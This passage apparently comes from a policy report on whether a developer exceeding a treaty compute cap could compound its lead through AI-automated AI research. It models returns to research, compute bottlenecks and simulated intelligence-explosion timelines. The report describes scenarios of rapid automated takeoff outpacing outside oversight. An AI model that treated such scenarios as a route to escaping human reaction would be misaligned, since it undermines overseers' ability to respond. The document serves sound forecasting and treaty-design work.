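If the pace of research rises with the square root of experimental compute, as Gan assumed, the 17% gain in efficiency makes research 8% faster. The speedup estimated from the code data is 4%. The better model would add roughly half a month to one month to the cheat's lead in each year of research. Spending the surplus on more experiments would add about as much or somewhat more.

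Even these small figures may be too high. The comparison includes increases in code that came from people learning to use the tools and changing how they worked. The three-week head start is also based on earlier years, when progress was slower. If models now improve twice as fast, 20% more compute gives a head start of about a week and a half, and the estimates in the table fall by half.

A cheating developer that was a model generation ahead would gain much more. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the research speed-up implied by the code data rose from 1.3x to 1.6x. A developer with the newer model would have done research about 26% faster than one with the older model, adding three months to its lead in a year. But that gap took three months of progress to open, rather than three weeks.

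No published study seems to have directly tested how much a model trained with 20% more compute speeds up research. Such a test would give similar research teams models that differ only in training compute and compare what the teams achieve. Running TasteVal on two such models would be cheaper, but its eight tasks are too few to reliably detect a difference of a few percent. METR's assessment compares a period with a lot of AI help to one with little, so it doesn't measure the effect of a 20% difference in compute.

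### How far to trust the numbers

People's ratings of their own productivity suggest a much larger difference between successive models. Heavy users at Anthropic reported a median gain of 2 times with Claude Opus 4.5, and the median in a later staff survey, in March 2026, was 4 times. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a single generation of models doubled what people could do. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quoted a thread whose author suspected that the Opus 4.5 figure was inflated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for a precise definition of the gain and for interviews by an outside party. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that such a survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

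The best-known evidence against trusting self-ratings is METR's 2025 trial, in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial still shows how wrong people can be about their own speed, but it used models that are now long out of date, so it doesn't show how AI affects developers today. METR (2026) reported in February that the trial has become difficult to repeat because developers now avoid doing some of their work without AI.

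Anthropic's 26% figure has a similar weakness, because copies of Claude both investigated and graded. If the company graded February and August the same way, consistent errors would affect the trend less than the level. But the trend is in AI's share of the work, and a treaty negotiator needs to know how much faster the work gets done.

Models are also still weak at parts of research that have no clear measure of success. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would manage an estimated 77%. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities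 are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These results are compatible with TasteVal, which gives the model a fixed problem and a score to improve. Models now do that kind of research better than experts, but people still have to decide which problems are worth working on. Consistent with this, METR's interviews at Anthropic found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

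This weakness currently limits the speed-up, but Amdahl's law implies that removing it would have a large effect. Suppose every task that AI takes over becomes ten times faster. If a better model raises the share of such tasks from 20% to 30%, research speeds up by 12%. Raising the share from 80% to 90% speeds up research by 47%, and raising it from 90% to 100% nearly doubles the speed. The same improvement in a model therefore speeds up research far more when people have little left to do. A few percent is a fair estimate of what 20% more compute adds to research speed today, but it could be much too low for a treaty signed when research is almost fully automated.

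Experts disagree about when that point will come, or whether it will come at all. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that participants' forecasts rested on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data did not necessarily bring them closer to agreement. If AI doubled the pace of progress, for example, someone who expects the last few tasks to resist automation could still predict that the speed-up will level off, while someone who expects those tasks to be automated too would see the start of a steep rise. Better evidence would be whether models improve at choosing research problems, and whether each new model raises the pace of research by more than the last one did. More reports of AI-written code would not settle the disagreement.

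## Whether the research loop accelerates or fades

The third premise of the compounding argument is that faster research keeps making itself faster. Better AI speeds up research, but each gain in efficiency takes more work than the last as the easy discoveries run out. The software feedback loop accelerates if AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder, and fades otherwise. The simplest case is a single developer that has a fixed stock of chips and can improve only its software.

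### The growth law

Most mathematical models of the loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI software it reads

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the developer's software, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, R is research effort and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles.

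As long as people do the research, R depends on how many of them the developer can hire. Once AI does all of it, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Writing R = kA and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so the loop accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls and the loop fades. If they are equal, A grows at a constant exponential rate. Researchers usually use the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, and the loop accelerates when r is above 1. In steady growth, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate r from historical data.

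Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an imagined AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If ideas then get harder to find and the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes three papers, ideas have still become harder to find, but the researchers need only a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

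### What r means in months

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 3 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 this factor is 0.87, so the doublings take 3, 2.6, 2.3 months and so on. The infinite series adds up to about 23 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. At r = 0.8 each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, so the total time grows without limit.

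| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Gain after 6 months | After 12 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.7× | 10× | 31× |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4× | 16× | 100× |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 4.5× | 38× | 21,000× |

For the first six months, the value of r hardly affects progress. A developer whose software had become four times as efficient in that time could not tell from its progress alone whether the loop would accelerate or fade. Even a fading loop is dangerous, because it still yields a tenfold gain in a year on fixed chips. Effective compute has recently grown that fast, but only with a huge expansion of hardware.

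Nobody expects the infinity to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares the equation to the exponential model of population growth, which describes the early years well but fails as the population runs into its limits. A fixed set of chips can do only so many operations a second, and there must be some best possible use of them. As software approaches that limit, r falls, reaching 0 when more research can bring no further improvement.

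The limit on efficiency gains may be a long way off. In Forethought's study of how fast and how large the loop could be, Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. They suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10²⁸ operations to train. Matching human learning would therefore improve efficiency about 10,000-fold, though they allow for anything from 100-fold to a million-fold. Better data and better learning methods than the brain's might multiply that by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, but much of that range is guesswork.

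The MIRI draft's upper limit on a training run is also 10²⁴ operations. If the estimate for human learning is right, a developer whose software kept improving could still build human-level AI under even that strict a cap.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved in some field with how fast research effort has grown. The estimate that Eth and Davidson rely on most comes from Epoch AI and covers image recognition from 2012 to 2022. Each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a family of logic problems.

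Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later produced estimates for three areas of AI research for Epoch AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports their central values as between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last interval excludes a fading loop.

These figures have several weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields if they defined the field too narrowly. Both sets of estimates measure how efficiently a model can be trained, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how efficiently a model can be used. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools, and including these would raise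 r.

The most serious problem with applying these estimates to a capped developer is that all the data come from years when compute was growing fast. Researchers could run more experiments each year and test ideas at scales nobody had reached before. Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress came from methods that help mainly in large training runs, which suggests that r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4 after allowing for improvements that the data leave out, then cut it to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware.

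Davidson and Houlden give their reasoning step by step:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer reach new scales of hardware, where easy discoveries are waiting | 1.7 |
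| Ideas get harder to find between now and full automation | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r starts above 1. Only the first row of the table is a measurement of r. The later steps raise it almost threefold and then lower it by 70%, so a modest change to any of them can change whether r ends up above 1. For the second step, they multiplied r by 2, which is between the roughly 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7, the final value in the table would have been almost exactly 1.

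Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reach a similar figure with a simpler calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research staff and compute for experiments also tripled, which gives a return of 1. They count compute as part of research effort, so their figure measures something slightly different from an r based on researchers alone. It also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the same calculation gives 2.1.

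The available estimates therefore put r near 1 or somewhat above it, though values well below or above that range are also plausible. An accelerating loop is a serious possibility, but the estimates are too uncertain to base a treaty's inspection rules on it.

### The same r can give very different speeds

Whether the loop accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, and how quickly it accelerates depends on their difference. Published estimates of that difference vary even more than estimates of r.

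Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

Davidson and Houlden's central values imply a much gentler acceleration. They expect a doubled AI workforce to raise the pace of progress by 23%, which corresponds to exponents of 0.3 and 0.25 in the growth law. The ratio of the exponents is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 3 months, the whole series takes more than seven years, compared with 23 months in the worked example. Efficiency would have to double 66 times before progress became ten times as fast, and the software would hit its limits well before that.

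The gentler version looks more realistic. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate one another's work. Part of the apparent effect probably came from compute growing at the same time as the number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that whether the loop accelerates or fades depends heavily on whether AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute for experiments.

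A project may also be able to use only so many researchers at once. The growth law allows progress at any speed, given enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others.

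On this view, acceleration depends on how fast developers get better at dividing up research and combining the results. If this ability grows as fast as the AI workforce, the usual condition for acceleration still holds. If it grows somewhat more slowly, so does the rate of acceleration. If it lags far enough behind, automating research speeds up progress but the pace then levels off, even with r above 1. Automated researchers have some advantages in coordinating, since copies of a model can share code and records of experiments without years of training. Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this, an estimate of r above 1 is weaker evidence for acceleration than it appears.

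### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The growth law with R = kA describes a developer whose AI does all the research. In late 2026 people still do part of it, so a better model speeds up only some of the work and the loop is weaker. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better software helps in this case. More efficient models supply more labour for the tasks AI can already do, while more capable models can take on new tasks.

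Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a better model would have to help research for the loop to sustain itself at this stage. Doubling training efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, by about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, that gain must roughly double research effort to keep progress from slowing, which is about 15% more effort per point.

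Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI gave Anthropic's staff no help at the start of that period and had made them four times as productive by the end, as they claimed, each point would have raised their productivity by only about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

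That conclusion could easily change with better data. At Ho's tenfold rate of algorithmic progress, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. If productivity had only doubled, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is below the threshold at either rate of progress. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase, because the same improvement in a model helps research more once AI does more of the work.

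An acceleration could also be brief. AI is better at improving some parts of model development than others, and is particularly good at those where a computer can quickly check the result. Suppose half of the compute goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it cannot. Even if AI cuts the compute needed for the first process to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They end when the unimproved part uses most of the compute, unless AI learns to improve that part as well.

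Other economists find faster growth when they include feedback from outside software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which discoveries in one speed up research in others. Better software helps engineers design better chips, for example, and a richer economy can pay for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single sector could produce explosive growth alone. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to formally infinite growth within six years.

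A compute cap would block much of this extra feedback, because better chips and higher revenue could give a developer little or no computing power above the limit. If the cap holds, the loop has to run on software improvements alone, so it needs a higher r to accelerate than it would without a cap.

### A simulation of full automation

Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over all AI research while compute stays fixed. They assume that the developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Because so much is uncertain, they ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Three parameters matter most:

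| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In each run, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches 0 at the limit. A year of progress here means a tenfold rise in effective compute. The simulation produced these probabilities:

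| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| Ten years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Most of the result for a full year comes from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so fitting three years of total progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Under their assumptions, the initial speed-up alone has a 60% chance of being greater than six. Ten years of progress in one would require a speed-up of 20, which has a 17% chance. The simulation gave 57% for three years of progress and 18% for ten, almost the same as if the pace had jumped once and then stayed constant. Over a year, the runs in which the loop accelerates roughly balance those in which it fades.

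The loop makes more difference over short periods. If the pace stayed constant after the initial jump, the chance of three years of progress within four months would be about 21%, and ten years would be impossible. The simulation gave 41% for three years and 12% for ten. Acceleration therefore matters mainly because it raises the chance that a developer makes several years of progress before anyone outside has time to react.

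In the median case there is little acceleration. The value of r falls from 1.2 to 1 about a sixth of the way to the limits, and by then the pace has risen by at most about a third. Progress then gradually slows, though it remains very fast for a long time.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5, which implies about 10 times for software. A simple economic model gave 15, and other methods gave 5 to 28 for comparable systems. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because earlier, weaker AI would already have made some of the easy discoveries. This has begun to happen, and if Anthropic's research is already about 2.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, reaching eight times the pace without AI would be a further gain of about threefold.

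A version of the simulation in which AI gradually takes over research gave a 59% chance of three years' progress in one year and a 32% chance of ten years' progress in one year. The second figure is higher than in the main version, probably because Davidson and Houlden assumed a higher initial r and more room for software to improve. They describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. It more reliably shows that full automation could make progress several times faster even if r is below 1.

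### Training time as a brake

In the growth law, every improvement immediately makes the AI researchers better. In practice, many improvements help only after the developer has trained a new model, and the largest training runs take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one pass around the loop the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, a developer can complete only a finite number of generations by any date. Each generation brings a finite gain, so efficiency never becomes infinite, however large r is, although progress can still accelerate enormously.

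Suppose the AI workforce in the worked example improves only when a new model arrives every three months, with r still at 1.2 and β at 1. Efficiency still doubles in the first three months. After a year it has risen 26-fold, compared with 38-fold when improvements take effect at once. After two years it has risen about 5,000-fold, whereas the original equation reaches infinity after about 23 months. Three-month training runs therefore slow growth mildly in the first year and much more later, when software in the original equation would double several times during a single run.

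*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limiting factor once research is fast enough. A developer could respond by shortening its training runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

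Faster training therefore uses up some of the gains that would otherwise go into capability. Davidson and Houlden tested this by assuming that training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In a typical accelerating run, software then has to double six times, instead of five, before the pace of progress doubles. The results hardly changed, with a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 19% chance of ten years of progress in one year. The correction slows acceleration, but it also slows the decline in runs where the loop fades, because a developer making slower progress can train for longer.

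Developers can also improve a model without training a new one. They can give it better tools, organise many copies into teams or add a short round of further training, and some of these changes take effect within days. Nobody has measured how far such methods can go before a developer needs a new base model. If these methods soon stop producing gains, the research loop will advance only with each new training run, every few weeks or months, however fast the AI researchers work in between.

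## How far research depends on compute for experiments

Theory seldom predicts which changes to a training method will help, so AI researchers have to test them, however fast they work. They train one model with a change and one without, compare the two, and repeat the test on larger models if the change looks promising. All of these training runs need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other development runs, and only 10% to the final training of models it released.

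A fixed stock of chips could therefore hold back the software feedback loop. If research depends heavily on compute, a party with 20% more compute does research almost 20% faster, but the loop cannot keep accelerating its research, because extra AI researchers soon have too few chips to test their ideas. If AI labour can replace experiments, the loop can keep accelerating research, but a few more chips for experiments speed it up only a little. The compounding argument is strongest when the surplus brings a large gain and the loop keeps accelerating research, but no assumption about how much research depends on compute gives both in full.

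### A formula for research

Economists often describe output from two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. For AI research it reads

research speed = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute for experiments and L is AI labour, each set to 1 at its present level. The weight α is the importance of compute relative to labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below 0, research needs both, so a shortage of either holds it back. When ρ is above 0, plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa used to combine code with other work.

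With equal weights, ρ = −0.5 and compute (K) fixed at 1, the formula becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/√L)², where L is labour. Ten times as much labour makes research 2.3 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 3.3 times as fast. As L grows without limit, 0.5/√L approaches zero and the speed approaches 1/0.5², or 4. Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could therefore never make research more than four times as fast with the same chips.

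The table compares this case with two others, and adds how much faster research would go with 20% more compute for experiments.

| AI labour | Speed at ρ = −0.5 | Gain from 20% more compute | Speed at ρ = 0 | Gain from 20% more compute | Speed at ρ = 0.5 | Gain from 20% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 15% | 3.2 | 10% | 4.3 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 18% | 10 | 10% | 30 | 2% |
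| 1,000 | 3.8 | 19% | 32 | 10% | 266 | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | 4 | 20% | No limit | 10% | No limit | 0% |

The value of the surplus barely depends on ρ at today's level of labour, but it depends heavily on ρ once AI labour is abundant. The compute elasticity of research is the percentage by which research speeds up when research compute rises by 1%. As labour grows, this elasticity rises from 0.5 towards 1 if ρ = −0.5, and falls from 0.5 towards 0 if ρ = 0.5.

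In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out when the loop can accelerate indefinitely. With ρ above 0, it can if the returns to research, r, are above 1. At ρ = 0 with equal weights, each 1% increase in labour raises research effort by only about 0.5%, so r has to be above 2. With ρ below 0, the loop accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers alone would cause an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Even without that, the loop could speed up for a while before it neared the ceiling.

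### Chips supply the labour too

In the table, all the surplus compute goes to experiments and labour stays fixed. Once AI does the research, a developer can use the same chips for experiments or for running AI researchers. A party with 20% more chips can run 20% more of both, and the formula then gives 20% more research effort whatever the value of ρ.

Research speed rises by less than research effort because researchers working in parallel duplicate work. Suppose research speed depends on the square root of compute for experiments and the square root of labour, and that quadrupling the number of AI researchers helps only as much as doubling each one's working speed. The elasticity of research speed to compute is then 0.75, with 0.5 from experiments and 0.25 from running more AI researchers, so 20% more chips make research 15% faster. Even if labour could completely replace experiments,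 the extra chips could run more AI researchers, which would make research about 6% faster on Forethought's central estimate.

Automation therefore makes the trade-off less stark. The cheat gains from its extra chips in every case, and whether the gain is closer to 6% or 20% depends on ρ.

Developers are already moving chips from experiments to running AI coders. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI expected more from additional AI labour than from the experiments those chips could have run. It does not show that experiments have become dispensable, because the share must have started at 1% or less and could still be small.

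### Guesses from other industries

Small changes in ρ can greatly change the ceiling on research speed. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 times the starting speed at ρ = −1, about 6 times at −0.4, 32 times at −0.2 and about 1,000 times at −0.1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from roughly −1.2 to −0.15. The value for American manufacturing is about −0.4. If AI research had the same value, it could go at most about six times as fast on fixed chips.

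Forethought gives several reasons to doubt the comparison. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it many thousandfold. The data cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whatever they have most of. AI researchers might do this in weeks. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

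The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to constrain progress. But they thought AI labour could get much more out of limited compute by planning experiments better, removing subtle bugs, stopping unpromising runs early and favouring improvements that need no large runs, such as better software around a model.

Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that compute would probably not hold the loop back in its early stages. The formula gives that conclusion less support at the low end of the range. With a thousand times as much labour, research goes 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at −0.2, where the compute elasticity has already reached 0.8. The guess also depends partly on Forethought's judgement that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, which is based on reasoning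 about what researchers could do and talking to some of them, not on measurements.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how easily AI companies can replace people with compute. They collected yearly data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period in which wages rose and computing became much cheaper. A company that can easily make this substitution should respond by using far more compute per employee, while the ratio should hardly change if the company needs the two in fixed proportions.

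One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Values above 1 mean that labour and compute replace each other easily, and values below 1 mean that research needs both. In the study's basic model σ was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. On this evidence, limited compute would not stop the feedback loop in which AI automates AI research.

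The basic model treats an operation as equally useful in every year. But if researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the newest ones, each experiment needs more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments, which they calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. On this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. In the theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

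Neither estimate is reliable, because there are only 27 observations and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate based on that number could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. An error in the ratio would change σ if the true ratio varied over the decade, but not if the assumed ratio was off by the same factor every year.

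The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to data and method. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, which is just low enough to imply that research needs both inputs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. They would like developers to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Failing that, a developer could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

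One historical argument counts against the extreme result. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. Forethought points out that algorithmic progress should have slowed if those experiments were the bottleneck, but it did not.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Much of the disagreement is about whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones, which Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* calls a key crux. If they do, a developer under the treaty's compute limit can keep finding improvements with little compute.

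About half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. Their compute requirements span so many orders of magnitude that even doubling a cap would have allowed few more of them. A 20% surplus would therefore mostly let a developer test more ideas in the same time, and would rarely make it possible to test an idea that the cap ruled out.

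However, among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 on this trend. That equals the MIRI draft's limit for a single training run, although Barnett's figure adds up all the experiments behind an innovation. Some of the growth may simply reflect researchers using the chips they had. But the catalogue covers only the research that introduced each idea, and confirming that an idea works at full scale often takes much more compute.

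Some algorithmic improvements yield larger gains at larger scales, which is another obstacle for a developer under a compute cap. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 for a developer working at the compute levels of notable models. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data accounts for another 3.7. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. For a developer using 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold over about a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give.

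They conclude that a limit on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful, since their advantage can look modest in small tests. The balance between model size and data illustrates this better than the transformer does. By their own estimate, the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the older design at 2017 compute levels, and its developers needed few operations to find it. Researchers had worked out the earlier rule for balancing model size and data on small models, where it gave nearly the right answer, and it went wrong only at larger scales.

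Algorithmic innovations help more in larger training runs, but this makes little difference for a small compute surplus. The total gain rises from about 8-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ operations to about 1,700-fold in runs of 10²², excluding one innovation whose effect was taken from other papers. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a run with 20% more compute gets about 6% more out of the same algorithms. The figures at the top of that range are extrapolated a long way from tiny models.

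Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what scale dependence could do to a capped loop. Suppose

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms are useless until training compute grows, and capability stays at T². A party with a compute margin of 1.2 would then keep a 44% advantage on this measure for as long as both sides stayed at the same compute, and neither could widen the gap through research.

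They also offer a more troubling interpretation of the same history, which is that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected larger runs every year. Under a lasting cap, researchers would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. No leading developer has spent years under such a cap, so past data can't show how much this would improve small runs.

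### If experiments were the only thing that mattered

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the strictest dependence. In their main model, algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute alone and labour adds nothing, so experimental compute replaces research effort in the growth law. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at r times that rate. The growth rates of training compute and algorithms are then both proportional to that of the developer's research and development compute. If that compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. Under a fixed cap on compute, algorithms would keep improving in this model, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

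Under OpenAI's projection of its own spending, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that AI systems will first be able to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

A test of the model compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training methods hardly differ from size to size. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, and 95% after a correction for how well each model's size suited its training data. This supports a steady relationship between training compute and time horizon, but it doesn't show that experiments drive algorithmic progress, because the same relationship could hold if labour drove it instead.

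Evidence from 2026 counts against the strict version of the claim, that only compute matters. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. For the strict version to hold, growth in the company's experimental compute would have had to speed up sharply, separately from its training compute. In Sherburn's TasteVal, the best model needed less experimental compute than the human experts, so better judgement replaced some of that compute.

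AI labour can do this only up to a point. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding them at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' budget paid for experiments as well as thinking, and spending more on both brought little further progress. In this case, the agents may have been limited more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of compute.

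### What a tenfold cut in compute would do

The compute elasticity of research covers only algorithms, but a developer with surplus compute also uses it to train models. One calculation combines the two effects for a developer that loses nine-tenths of its research and development compute, and the result also applies to a surplus.

The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In this model, automated coding helps less as experimental compute runs short, and the fastest progress comes from better research taste, meaning skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. The group assumes, based on surveys and interviews, that ten times the experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times as fast, an elasticity of 0.4. It acknowledges that projects with abundant labour might switch to research that needs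 fewer experiments, but the model does not include this possibility.

Let E now stand for the effective compute that has gone into the developer's best model so far, T for the operations it spends on training each year, and A for the efficiency of its software. Then

dE/dt = T × A

An improvement in software thus raises the value of training from then on, without upgrading training that is already finished. The growth rate of capability is g = T × A / E. If T × A itself grows at the rate h, calculus gives

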